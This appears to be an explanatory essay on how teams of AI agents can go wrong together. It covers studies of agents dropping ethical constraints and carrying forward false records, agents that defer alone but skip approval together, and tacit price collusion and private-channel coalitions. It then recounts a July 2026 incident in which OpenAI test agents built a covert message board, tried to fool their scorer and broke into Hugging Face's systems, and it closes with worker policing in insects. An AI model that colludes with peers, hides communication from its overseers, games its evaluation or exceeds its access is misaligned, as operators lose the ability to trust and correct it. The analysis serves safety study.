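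Shen and colleagues looked for causes of the gap in the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to drop any constraint that their own assignment didn't mention. When other agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Some agents added a caveat to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. Reviewers often approved work without comparing it with their own. One reviewer had written a balanced ranking method for the news task but approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation. These explanations are less certain than the gap because they come from reading transcripts.

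The size of the gap depended heavily on the model and much less on how the researchers arranged the team. They repeated the experiments with the newer Opus 4.5, again scoring ethics from 0 to 1.

| Task | Team's ethics score relative to a single agent, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

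Better training nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the news task, it made both equally more cautious, so the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, whereas GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics both alone and in a team. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The researchers built the conflict between profit and ethics into the tasks, but in the main experiments they didn't tell any agent to ignore ethics.

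A smaller experiment shows how a false account can build up step by step. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company in which five agents with different jobs dealt with a customer's outage. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that a decision to hold an approval had caused the delay. The engineering agent worked from that note and left the decision out altogether, and the operations agent then updated the official record to match. In round 5 all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario kept to the facts. The blog's author had tried several scenarios without such drift before finding this one, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often.

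Anthropic found a related weakness when it divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were each held by only one agent. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

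The five supplier scorers have some protection against this, because each reads every document and judges the supplier as a whole. They would lose that protection if the orchestrator gave the bids to one subagent, the delivery records to another and the reviews to a third. The company's distrust of suppliers with only one factory could then be missing from the result because no subagent was assigned to consider it.

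Warnings can get lost even if every scorer reads everything. Suppose one scorer notices that supplier A's safety certificate looks forged. Like the consultancy agents that added caveats, it writes a warning but lowers A's score by only one point. A's average falls from 7.6 to 7.4, still above B's 7.2. An orchestrator that only averages the scores will choose A.

### Agents that would each wait for approval alone

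An agent is corrigible if it allows humans to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows what the action is really worth but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting is useful because the human will probably block a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one. Suppose the agent believes that the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

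|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent therefore defers if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human's judgement enough.

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to two agents that each control one advertising campaign under the same human manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Both variances and β equal 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If the other campaign is off, each agent waits, because 0.48 is below 0.5.

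If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. If the second agent has decided to launch, the first agent can launch too and move 40% of the budget from a campaign it distrusts to one it likes. It expects to gain 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384. The variance of that gain is 0.4² × (1 + 1) = 0.32, so the threshold drops to 0.16. The expected gain is now well above it, so the agent launches without asking. The second agent has the same kind of reason to launch. Both launching is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change alone.

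Each agent acts early because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, not because it wants to escape oversight in general. The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, since agents that would wait alone then also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues report that it can return under many other ways of combining the values.

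The paper proves this for a simplified game and doesn't test it on AI models. The two agents know each other's beliefs, but they choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Everyone, including the human, receives the same payoff. The game has no orchestrator, though one could take the human's place as overseer.

The result doesn't apply to supplier scorers that can only submit scores, because they can't act without approval. It could apply if two subagents were each allowed to negotiate and sign a contract with one supplier, and the company then split its order between the suppliers under contract. Each subagent might sign early to stop the orchestrator from giving the whole order to a supplier the subagent thought was worse.

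### Matching prices without messages

Agents can also coordinate tacitly by responding to the same public signals. Economists study this with a Bertrand game, in which competing sellers set prices and customers favour the cheapest. If the products are identical, each seller can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, so in a single round the price should fall to about what the product costs to supply. Over many rounds, sellers can earn more by all keeping prices high, if each expects undercutting to start a price war.

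Anthropic had three to eight agents play such a game, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent proposed in the first round that they avoid a price war, and by round 3 the group had agreed on explicit minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to one price. In its account, Anthropic doesn't report how far the agents' matched prices were above the wholesale price.

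Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured prices against the competitive level. Their sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and could not talk to one another. The researchers made some sellers patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
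| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Tacit collusion was therefore real but easy to disrupt. Giving the agents different goals or different information weakened it, and it didn't last with five sellers. Using models of different sizes did little to weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

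What the agents can see also seems to affect the prices they set. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) gave some agents the full price history, including rivals' prices, and had them set a new price every round. These agents could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Other agents received only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plan at intervals, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differed in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring the agents' chain of thought can't detect the collusion either.

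The researchers gave these sellers a profit motive but no orchestrator. The supplier scorers, by contrast, score once and don't see one another's scores, so they could adjust their scores to match only if the orchestrator circulated the first scores and asked for a second round. A fifth seller makes a high price harder to sustain because every seller is tempted to undercut, whereas a fifth scorer with the same slant as the other four has no reason to score differently.

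### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model may make the same choices without a public signal. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

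Such uniformity can harm the agents themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best if all cooperate but each is tempted to defect, the agents all defected at the same moment and their rewards collapsed. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

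Anthropic gave these agents the same model and similar contexts, though it didn't tell them to make the same choices. It expects more variety among agents in ordinary use. The agents were also mostly peers, without an orchestrator to combine their work. Still, the five supplier scorers work under conditions close to those in the experiment, because they share a model, a brief and a set of documents.

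Suppose each scorer has a 20% chance of taking a point off supplier A for a reason it doesn't report. A loses to B if at least three of the five do so. If the scorers decide independently, that happens about 6% of the time. If they always make the same choice, it happens 20% of the time. When all five take a point off, A's scores fall from 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8 to 7, 6, 7, 6 and 7. The spread is unchanged, so an orchestrator that looks for outliers will find none.

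### Agreement over a side channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some members of a cooperative team can talk in private. In one task, agents representing software engineers divided up tickets (small items of work). In another, hospital departments scheduled patients while an agent called the provisioner moved supplies around. In the third, agents arranged meetings. The agents discussed their plans over several rounds and then each committed to an action.

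The team's objective was to maximise a total reward, and the researchers could work out how much of it each agent had earned. This let them define an agent's regret as the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what everyone else did:

regret = best reward available to the agent − reward it received

They then compared the agents that shared the private channel, whom they call the coalition, with the rest of the team:

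coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

If two agents in a team of six form a coalition and have regrets of 1 and 3, their average regret is 2. If the other four have regrets of 4, 5, 5 and 6, their average is 5. The coalition advantage is then 5 minus 2, or 3, which means the coalition's members came closer to their best options than their teammates did. Such an advantage can arise by luck, so Nakamura and colleagues also ran each problem with only a public channel and measured the difference. Separately, a language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

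The researchers tested 19 models on the ticket task in two conditions. In one, two agents got a private channel and no hint that they should collude. In the other, the researchers also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel, no other instruction | Private channel and instruction to favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
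| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the models in the first column as showing "unprompted collusion", but 11 out of 19 is close to what chance would produce. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 would go up about a third of the time. The paper's own statistical test also found no clear effect on coalition advantage. The private channel raised it by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to 1.19, which includes zero. The channel did raise the message score, by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini found a significant rise in coalition advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because its earlier result was high.

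Even the increase in suspicious talk may be partly innocent. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the two agents an extra chance to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from that of secrecy.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

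Agents often planned in their messages to collude, then chose actions that didn't favour the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". To check whether colluding agents running on the model Kimi K2 had lacked good options, they let those agents choose before everyone else. The agents still gained little, although better choices were open to them, which suggests that they were bad at coordinating. In other cases, coalitions gained an advantage while their messages raised little suspicion.

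Smaller models tended to gain more from an unprompted private channel than larger ones did. Of the six models tested on all three tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage, even when told to favour the coalition.

A coalition's success also depended on its members' roles. The provisioner in the hospital task controlled supplies that every department needed. When the researchers told coalitions to help themselves discreetly, those that included the provisioner had very low regret, between 0.02 and 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for coalitions of departments without it. The hospitals' overall performance stayed close to normal in both cases, so a supervisor who checked only the total would have seen nothing wrong.

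The pattern of connections between agents also mattered. Teams in which every agent could message every other were less susceptible to unprompted collusion. In the meeting task, the researchers had some agents repeat the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable. The more agents repeated it, the more their teammates believed it, and in most networks the increase was roughly proportional. The final schedule suffered less than these beliefs would suggest. When each dishonest agent spread a different claim, teammates in closely connected networks often rejected the claims after checking with their neighbours.

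Exposing the private messages weakened deliberate collusion. In 40 pairs of runs with agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition plans to the whole team. Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

The researchers created the private channel in all these experiments, and in those on deliberate collusion they also supplied the goal. The agents were peers with no orchestrator. Nakamura and colleagues cite a case of such coordination outside a staged test, in which OpenAI agents left one another messages in July 2026.

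Unlike the ticket agents, the supplier scorers don't earn separate rewards, so coalition advantage would not transfer to them directly. The company could instead run the comparison with and without a private channel and see whether a different supplier wins. The channel would make it easier for three scorers to each lower supplier A's score by a point, but the experiments give little reason to expect that the channel alone would lead them to do so.

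The closest counterpart to the provisioner would be a subagent that gathers the documents for all five scorers. If it and one scorer both favoured supplier B, it could leave out supplier A's best delivery records. The other four scorers would then honestly give A lower scores, unaware of the coalition.

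## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In most of the experiments on collusion, researchers gave the agents a private channel and often a reason to use it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made their own channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

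Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. During six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to read them.

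### From stray notes to a message board

OpenAI's agents got software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, which many agents shared and could write to. In May, an agent in training needed a protein file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login details, so they could do this without exploiting any flaw.

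| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first request for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly thanks to information on the board |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the store, which erases the board |
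| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network leads staff to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

According to OpenAI's report, responders had noticed the first board by 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp its significance when they had the store rebuilt. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave a simpler account, writing that OpenAI had cleared the board without detecting it.

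Erasing the board removed the messages but did not change the model. According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, while the first board was in use. OpenAI confirms that the agents behind the new board had trained during that period. Any habit of looking for other agents learned in that training would have remained in the weights. The agents may also have reinvented the board because they faced the same obstacles. The agent that started the main board on 8 July didn't know that others had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier, so the idea arose at least twice that day.

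The agents whose activity helped expose the affair on 19 July included some running on a different research model. They had found material that earlier agents left in the store and used it to regain access that OpenAI had not granted.

### An unofficial leader

The founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible. It could see other agents using the same store and could create folders there, so it asked for ideas in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Identical weights may therefore help agents understand one another as well as act alike.

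About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger computing budget, so it could run for longer, and it asked the founder for its notes. The founder sent a file of its findings and let this successor take over the research. The successor decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

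Nobody had given the successor any authority, but it had the founder's notes and enough budget to outlast most of the agents it recruited. This case fits well with Beekman and Ratnieks's suggestion that information gives power in insect societies.

Several temporary coordinators led overlapping projects, a looser structure than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes. The successor sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over all its active periods. With a sample of only 30, the true share of agents that received work from it, directly or through others, could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to nearly half. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, dividing it into "lanes" and assigning agents to them.

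Their rules were informal too. An agent could claim to be the "owner" of a shared resource, or post HOLD, STOP or VETO to block an action. In one team, the only agent allowed to write to a shared location went silent. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Agents also complained that others had ignored a HOLD and overwritten their work.

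On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature can show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent deserves trust or ever had authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

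The group also depended on agents whose runs could end at any moment. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack's 11 most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. The attack lost momentum before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Losing its coordinators may have weakened the group, but it had also lost many other agents and had found little that helped with the test.

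### Risking a task for the group

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way. An agent that had seen its answer considered itself "poisoned", meaning that it expected the scorer to disqualify it even if it later solved the task properly.

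OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to make their transcripts look legitimate, replace the software they were supposed to exploit, or interfere with the scoring.

Some of this research required agents to put their own tasks at risk. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how scoring works. One agent proposed leaving a program behind that would report to the board when scoring began. A faulty program could make the agent fail, and a working one would send its report only after the agent had stopped running. Several agents tried it anyway, and one described its contribution as altruistic. Other agents volunteered to crash the software they needed for their own tasks, to see whether an easier version would replace it.

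The successor had some long-running agents find agents with little budget left and talk them into these experiments. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, and that the result would save "hundreds". The recruit appears to have gone ahead. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer's transcript ended just after it tried to force its environment to restart, and its peers warned everyone not to repeat the test.

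These agents tended to make sacrifices for their peers when they had little left to lose, which is also when bumblebee workers turn against their queen. In Hamilton's rule, the cost c was close to zero for an agent that was poisoned or near the end of its budget, so even a weak inclination to help could outweigh it. Agents did consider what they stood to lose. The one that had proposed the reporting program removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. An agent with a very large budget left fits this pattern less clearly. It hesitated to give up its run until its peers persuaded it, but it too was poisoned and reasoned that its prospects might already be "near zero".

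Self-interest explains some of these sacrifices, since an agent with an impossible task could benefit from any general way of fooling the scorer. But it doesn't explain why agents installed reporting programs whose results they would never see. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free-riding, and saw agents share discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

### Why agents joined the attack

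The attack grew out of the same effort, as agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new participants on 11 July and had an AI agent sort the reasons they gave in their chains of thought. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely.

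| Reason given for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

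OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues emphasise the scorer more, as it was the main motive for about 60% of these agents, while solutions and transcripts were the main motive for about 30%. They acknowledge that the two motives are often hard to separate.

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because the attack might help them pass the test, and then taken tasks from the hierarchy. But an agent trained to accept work from others might do so without mentioning it.

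Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but none tried to alert a human.

### Impossible tasks and persistence

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

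The share of tasks that were impossible by the permitted route may be even higher. Wijk and colleagues cite the test creators' estimate of 30–40%. If that is right, models must have obtained correct answers to some of these tasks by other means.

The effect of persistence is harder to separate from that of task difficulty. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they had worked. But agents that solve their tasks stop early, while those with impossible tasks keep going and have more time to explore. OpenAI had also given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare agents with equal budgets on solvable and impossible tasks.

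Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, relate the incident to a theory of human behaviour that the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1938. Merton argued that people tend to invent their own methods when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate means of reaching it. Later criminologists added that illegitimate means must also be available. The agents had a goal, a blocked route and a shared store that they could misuse. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incident has the structure the theory describes, not that the theory identifies its cause. The theory accounts well for the 93% but less well for the sacrifices, because a blocked goal gives an agent a reason to cheat for itself, not to give up its own chances for others.

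### What collaboration training may have taught

OpenAI's third explanation could fill that gap. The company trains its frontier models to work in teams, with one model launching a few subagents and all of them exchanging information through an official tool. It had trained the research model behind most of the incident particularly for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating spread from the official tool to any channel an agent could find.

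It found traces of this when it reviewed old training runs. Agents first wrote notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and started communicating there, even when the official tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

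This account is plausible, but OpenAI has not reported testing it by training a similar model without the collaboration tool. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to a test in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, where they recreated four steps of the incident with publicly available models and ran each step 64 times. Asking other agents for help was the hardest behaviour to produce, but it became much more common when they added a prompt line saying the model had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents. That line is a rough substitute for real training, because it may have worked merely as a hint. They also placed one real agent among simulated ones and had to guess what notes the original agents had seen.

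Models differed greatly in how much they considered other agents. At the step where an agent could share a discovery, GLM 5.2 reasoned about its peers only 2% of the time, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and often went on to share the discovery. Slocum and colleagues expect models to consider other agents more as companies do more multi-agent training.

Another reproduction suggests that asking for help is not enough to create an organisation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that agents began coordinating on a shared board when a single configuration line listed it and no rule forbade messages. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none of them shared its key there. Most readers of OpenAI's board had impossible tasks too, so they had a reason to look for messages and reply.

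The Foundation sees the same question in a second case, in which instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, so this case can't settle the cause. The Foundation would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned from reinforcement learning that coordination is generally useful. A developer might fix a problem caused by subagent training by changing that training, but if models have learned the more general lesson, the problem could return wherever coordination earns reward.

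Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026) that he was "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded, because the industry is encouraging agents to collaborate. Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where agents coordinate on a shared message board.

### The effect of production prompts

The agents ran with lightweight prompts and reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents on ExploitGym compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds.

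A hundredfold drop without retraining suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the prompt's wording. It also measured break-ins rather than messages, so agents with the production prompt might still build a message board and use it for something less conspicuous.

### Peer influence or shared circumstances

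The accounts disagree more about how the group affected its members than about the events. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that were generally inclined to help their peers and thought the board's research would be broadly useful. The researchers did not investigate how training had produced that inclination. The Foundation argues that the group made individual misalignment worse because agents took their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. It relied on OpenAI's conference talk of 5 August and wrote before the full reports were public.

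The participation figures support the Foundation less than they first seem to, because the agents involved were far from typical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some only briefly. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them ever took part in the board, and most of those had found it while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. The Foundation itself notes that such agents may have been unusually easy to persuade.

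The timing is equally ambiguous. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack rose quickly from about 20% once one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face worked. The agents that joined may have been following their peers, or each may have recognised a promising opportunity for itself. Neither account includes a clean test, which would give stuck agents the same discovery with and without messages showing that others were using it.

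The Foundation also predicts that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, because agents with ambitious goals need the most help and so have the most reason to recruit others. It considers the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents' final goal was still only to pass a test, but their methods escalated from asking for an idea to attacking another company.

### What an orchestrator would change

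The agents organised themselves against their operator's wishes, but the incident only partly matches collective subversion, because each agent had its own task and they had no common orchestrator or shared result to corrupt. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public uses, so the behaviour wasn't confined to the research model. However, OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test.

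Supplier scorers could face similar starting conditions. Suppose supplier A's delivery record is missing from a folder that all five scorers can write to, and the orchestrator rejects any table with gaps. One scorer might leave a note in the folder asking for the figure. Another might reply with an estimate, and all five might then report it as fact. The orchestrator would receive five matching figures, with nothing to show that one scorer had made up the number.

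The scorers, however, would have an orchestrator that could send them new instructions. The ExploitGym agents had only their original task prompt, so no official coordinator was giving competing orders when hundreds of them accepted work from an unofficial leader. No one has tested whether a subagent would follow its orchestrator or an unofficial leader if their orders conflicted.

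## Policing by fellow workers and reporting by fellow agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board where OpenAI's agents planned their attack in July 2026, and none of them told a human. In honey bee colonies with a queen, by contrast, workers usually eat eggs that other workers lay.

### How workers find and destroy eggs

Honey bees rear males in wider cells than those for workers, and both the queen and some workers lay male eggs in them. Other workers tell the eggs apart by chemical cues, and they soon eat the workers' eggs and spare the queen's. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher demonstrated this in 1989.

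Wenseleers and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate by Ratnieks that about 2% of workers' eggs survive until they hatch. Counts by Visscher suggest that a similar share reach adulthood, since workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen but mother only about 0.12% of the adult males. These percentages imply that a male egg is roughly 60 times as likely to reach adulthood if the queen laid it.

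Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, tested whether workers destroy only eggs that would die anyway. They studied *Bombus terrestris*, the bumblebee whose queen eats many of her workers' eggs. They divided nine colonies with wire mesh, with the queen and five workers on one side and all the other workers on the other. They then moved eggs from both sides into wax plates in an incubator and used genetic markers to check who had laid them. Workers' male eggs hatched as well as the queen's did, so workers in an intact colony are destroying healthy eggs. Workers tell the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs by cues on the eggs and on the wax cells around them, and these cues almost certainly come from the queen.

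Because a *B. terrestris* queen mates only once, her workers have no genetic reason to protect her eggs in particular. Some of the workers that eat eggs also lay them. Zanette and colleagues conclude that policing in this species almost certainly began as competition, with each laying worker removing her rivals' eggs. They call this "selfish" policing. It can help the queen even if the workers involved gain nothing from her success.

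Policing also occurs among clones. In some populations of the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, workers produce daughters without mating, and nestmates attack those that try to reproduce out of turn. Differences in relatedness can't explain this if the ants are genetically identical. The more likely benefit is that having fewer egg-layers leaves more ants to do the colony's work.

### How effective policing has to be

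Destroying a worker's egg doesn't stop her from laying another, but it can make laying futile. Wenseleers and colleagues calculated how effective this policing must be before natural selection favours workers that don't lay at all.

Suppose a colony has n workers and a queen who lays q times as many male eggs as one laying worker. Other workers destroy a share P of workers' eggs and none of the queen's. If one worker starts to lay, her sons replace a fraction (1 − P)/q of the queen's. She is related by 1/2 to a son and 1/4 to a brother, so she gains 1/4 for each replacement. But she also stops working, which lowers the colony's output of both sexes by a fraction k/n, where k describes how steeply output falls. This costs her brothers, related by 1/4, and sisters, related by r. Laying doesn't pay if

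(1 − P)/q × 1/4 < k/n × (1/4 + r)

which rearranges to

P > 1 − k(1 + 4r) / (n/q)

In a honey bee colony of 30,000 workers whose queen lays 300 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, n/q is 100. If k is 1 and r is 0.3, policing must destroy more than 1 − 2.2/100, or 97.8%, of workers' eggs. The observed figure is about 98%, which is just enough. The threshold is so high because one worker's labour adds so little to a colony of 30,000 that even a small chance of a surviving son can outweigh it.

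The model predicts that many more workers would lay eggs without policing. Wenseleers and colleagues compare its predictions with counts from colonies with a queen and colonies that had lost theirs.

| Species | Predicted share laying, queen present, no policing | Observed, queen present | Predicted, queen lost | Observed, queen lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 54% | 0.01–0.1% | 70% | 36% |
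| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 33% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 14% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

Honey bee and common wasp workers police each other effectively, and far fewer of them lay eggs than would be expected from relatedness alone. Among paper wasps, the share of workers that lay eggs is exactly what would be expected from relatedness, which is consistent with little or no policing.

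The model is better at explaining why policing discourages laying than at predicting how many workers will lay. If the honey bee queen laid 150 times as many male eggs as a worker instead of 300, the threshold would rise to 98.9%. Policing at 98% would then be below it, and the full model would predict that about a quarter of the workers lay, hundreds of times as many as biologists find. The model also leaves out attacks on laying workers, which may account for some of the difference.

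Three species are too few to establish a general pattern. Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared more species in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. If only relatedness mattered, more workers would have laid in those species, because their workers tend to be less related to each other and therefore more inclined to lay.

Workers that don't lay eggs under policing can still reproduce. In nine studies of honey bee colonies with a queen, the average share of workers with partly developed ovaries ranged from 6% to 43%. These workers may be preparing for the queen's death, after which policing stops and many of them lay eggs.

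### Eggs that escape and clones that invade

Policing depends on telling workers' eggs from the queen's, so workers can defeat it by laying eggs that others don't remove. This happens in a few lines of "anarchistic" honey bees, whose workers raise sons while the queen is still alive. Their eggs presumably pass for the queen's. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that such resistance could cause temporary "episodes of revolution" in a species that normally polices well.

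Workers of the Cape honey bee of South Africa have less reason to police each other. A Cape worker can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, and each daughter is nearly a copy of her. Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen point out in *Unusual modes of reproduction in social insects* that her fellow workers are as closely related to these daughters as to the queen's, so they gain nothing by destroying her eggs. As expected, Cape bees police weakly. In colonies with a queen, up to 10.5% of workers have been the daughters of other workers, and in several studies about half of the new queens were workers' daughters.

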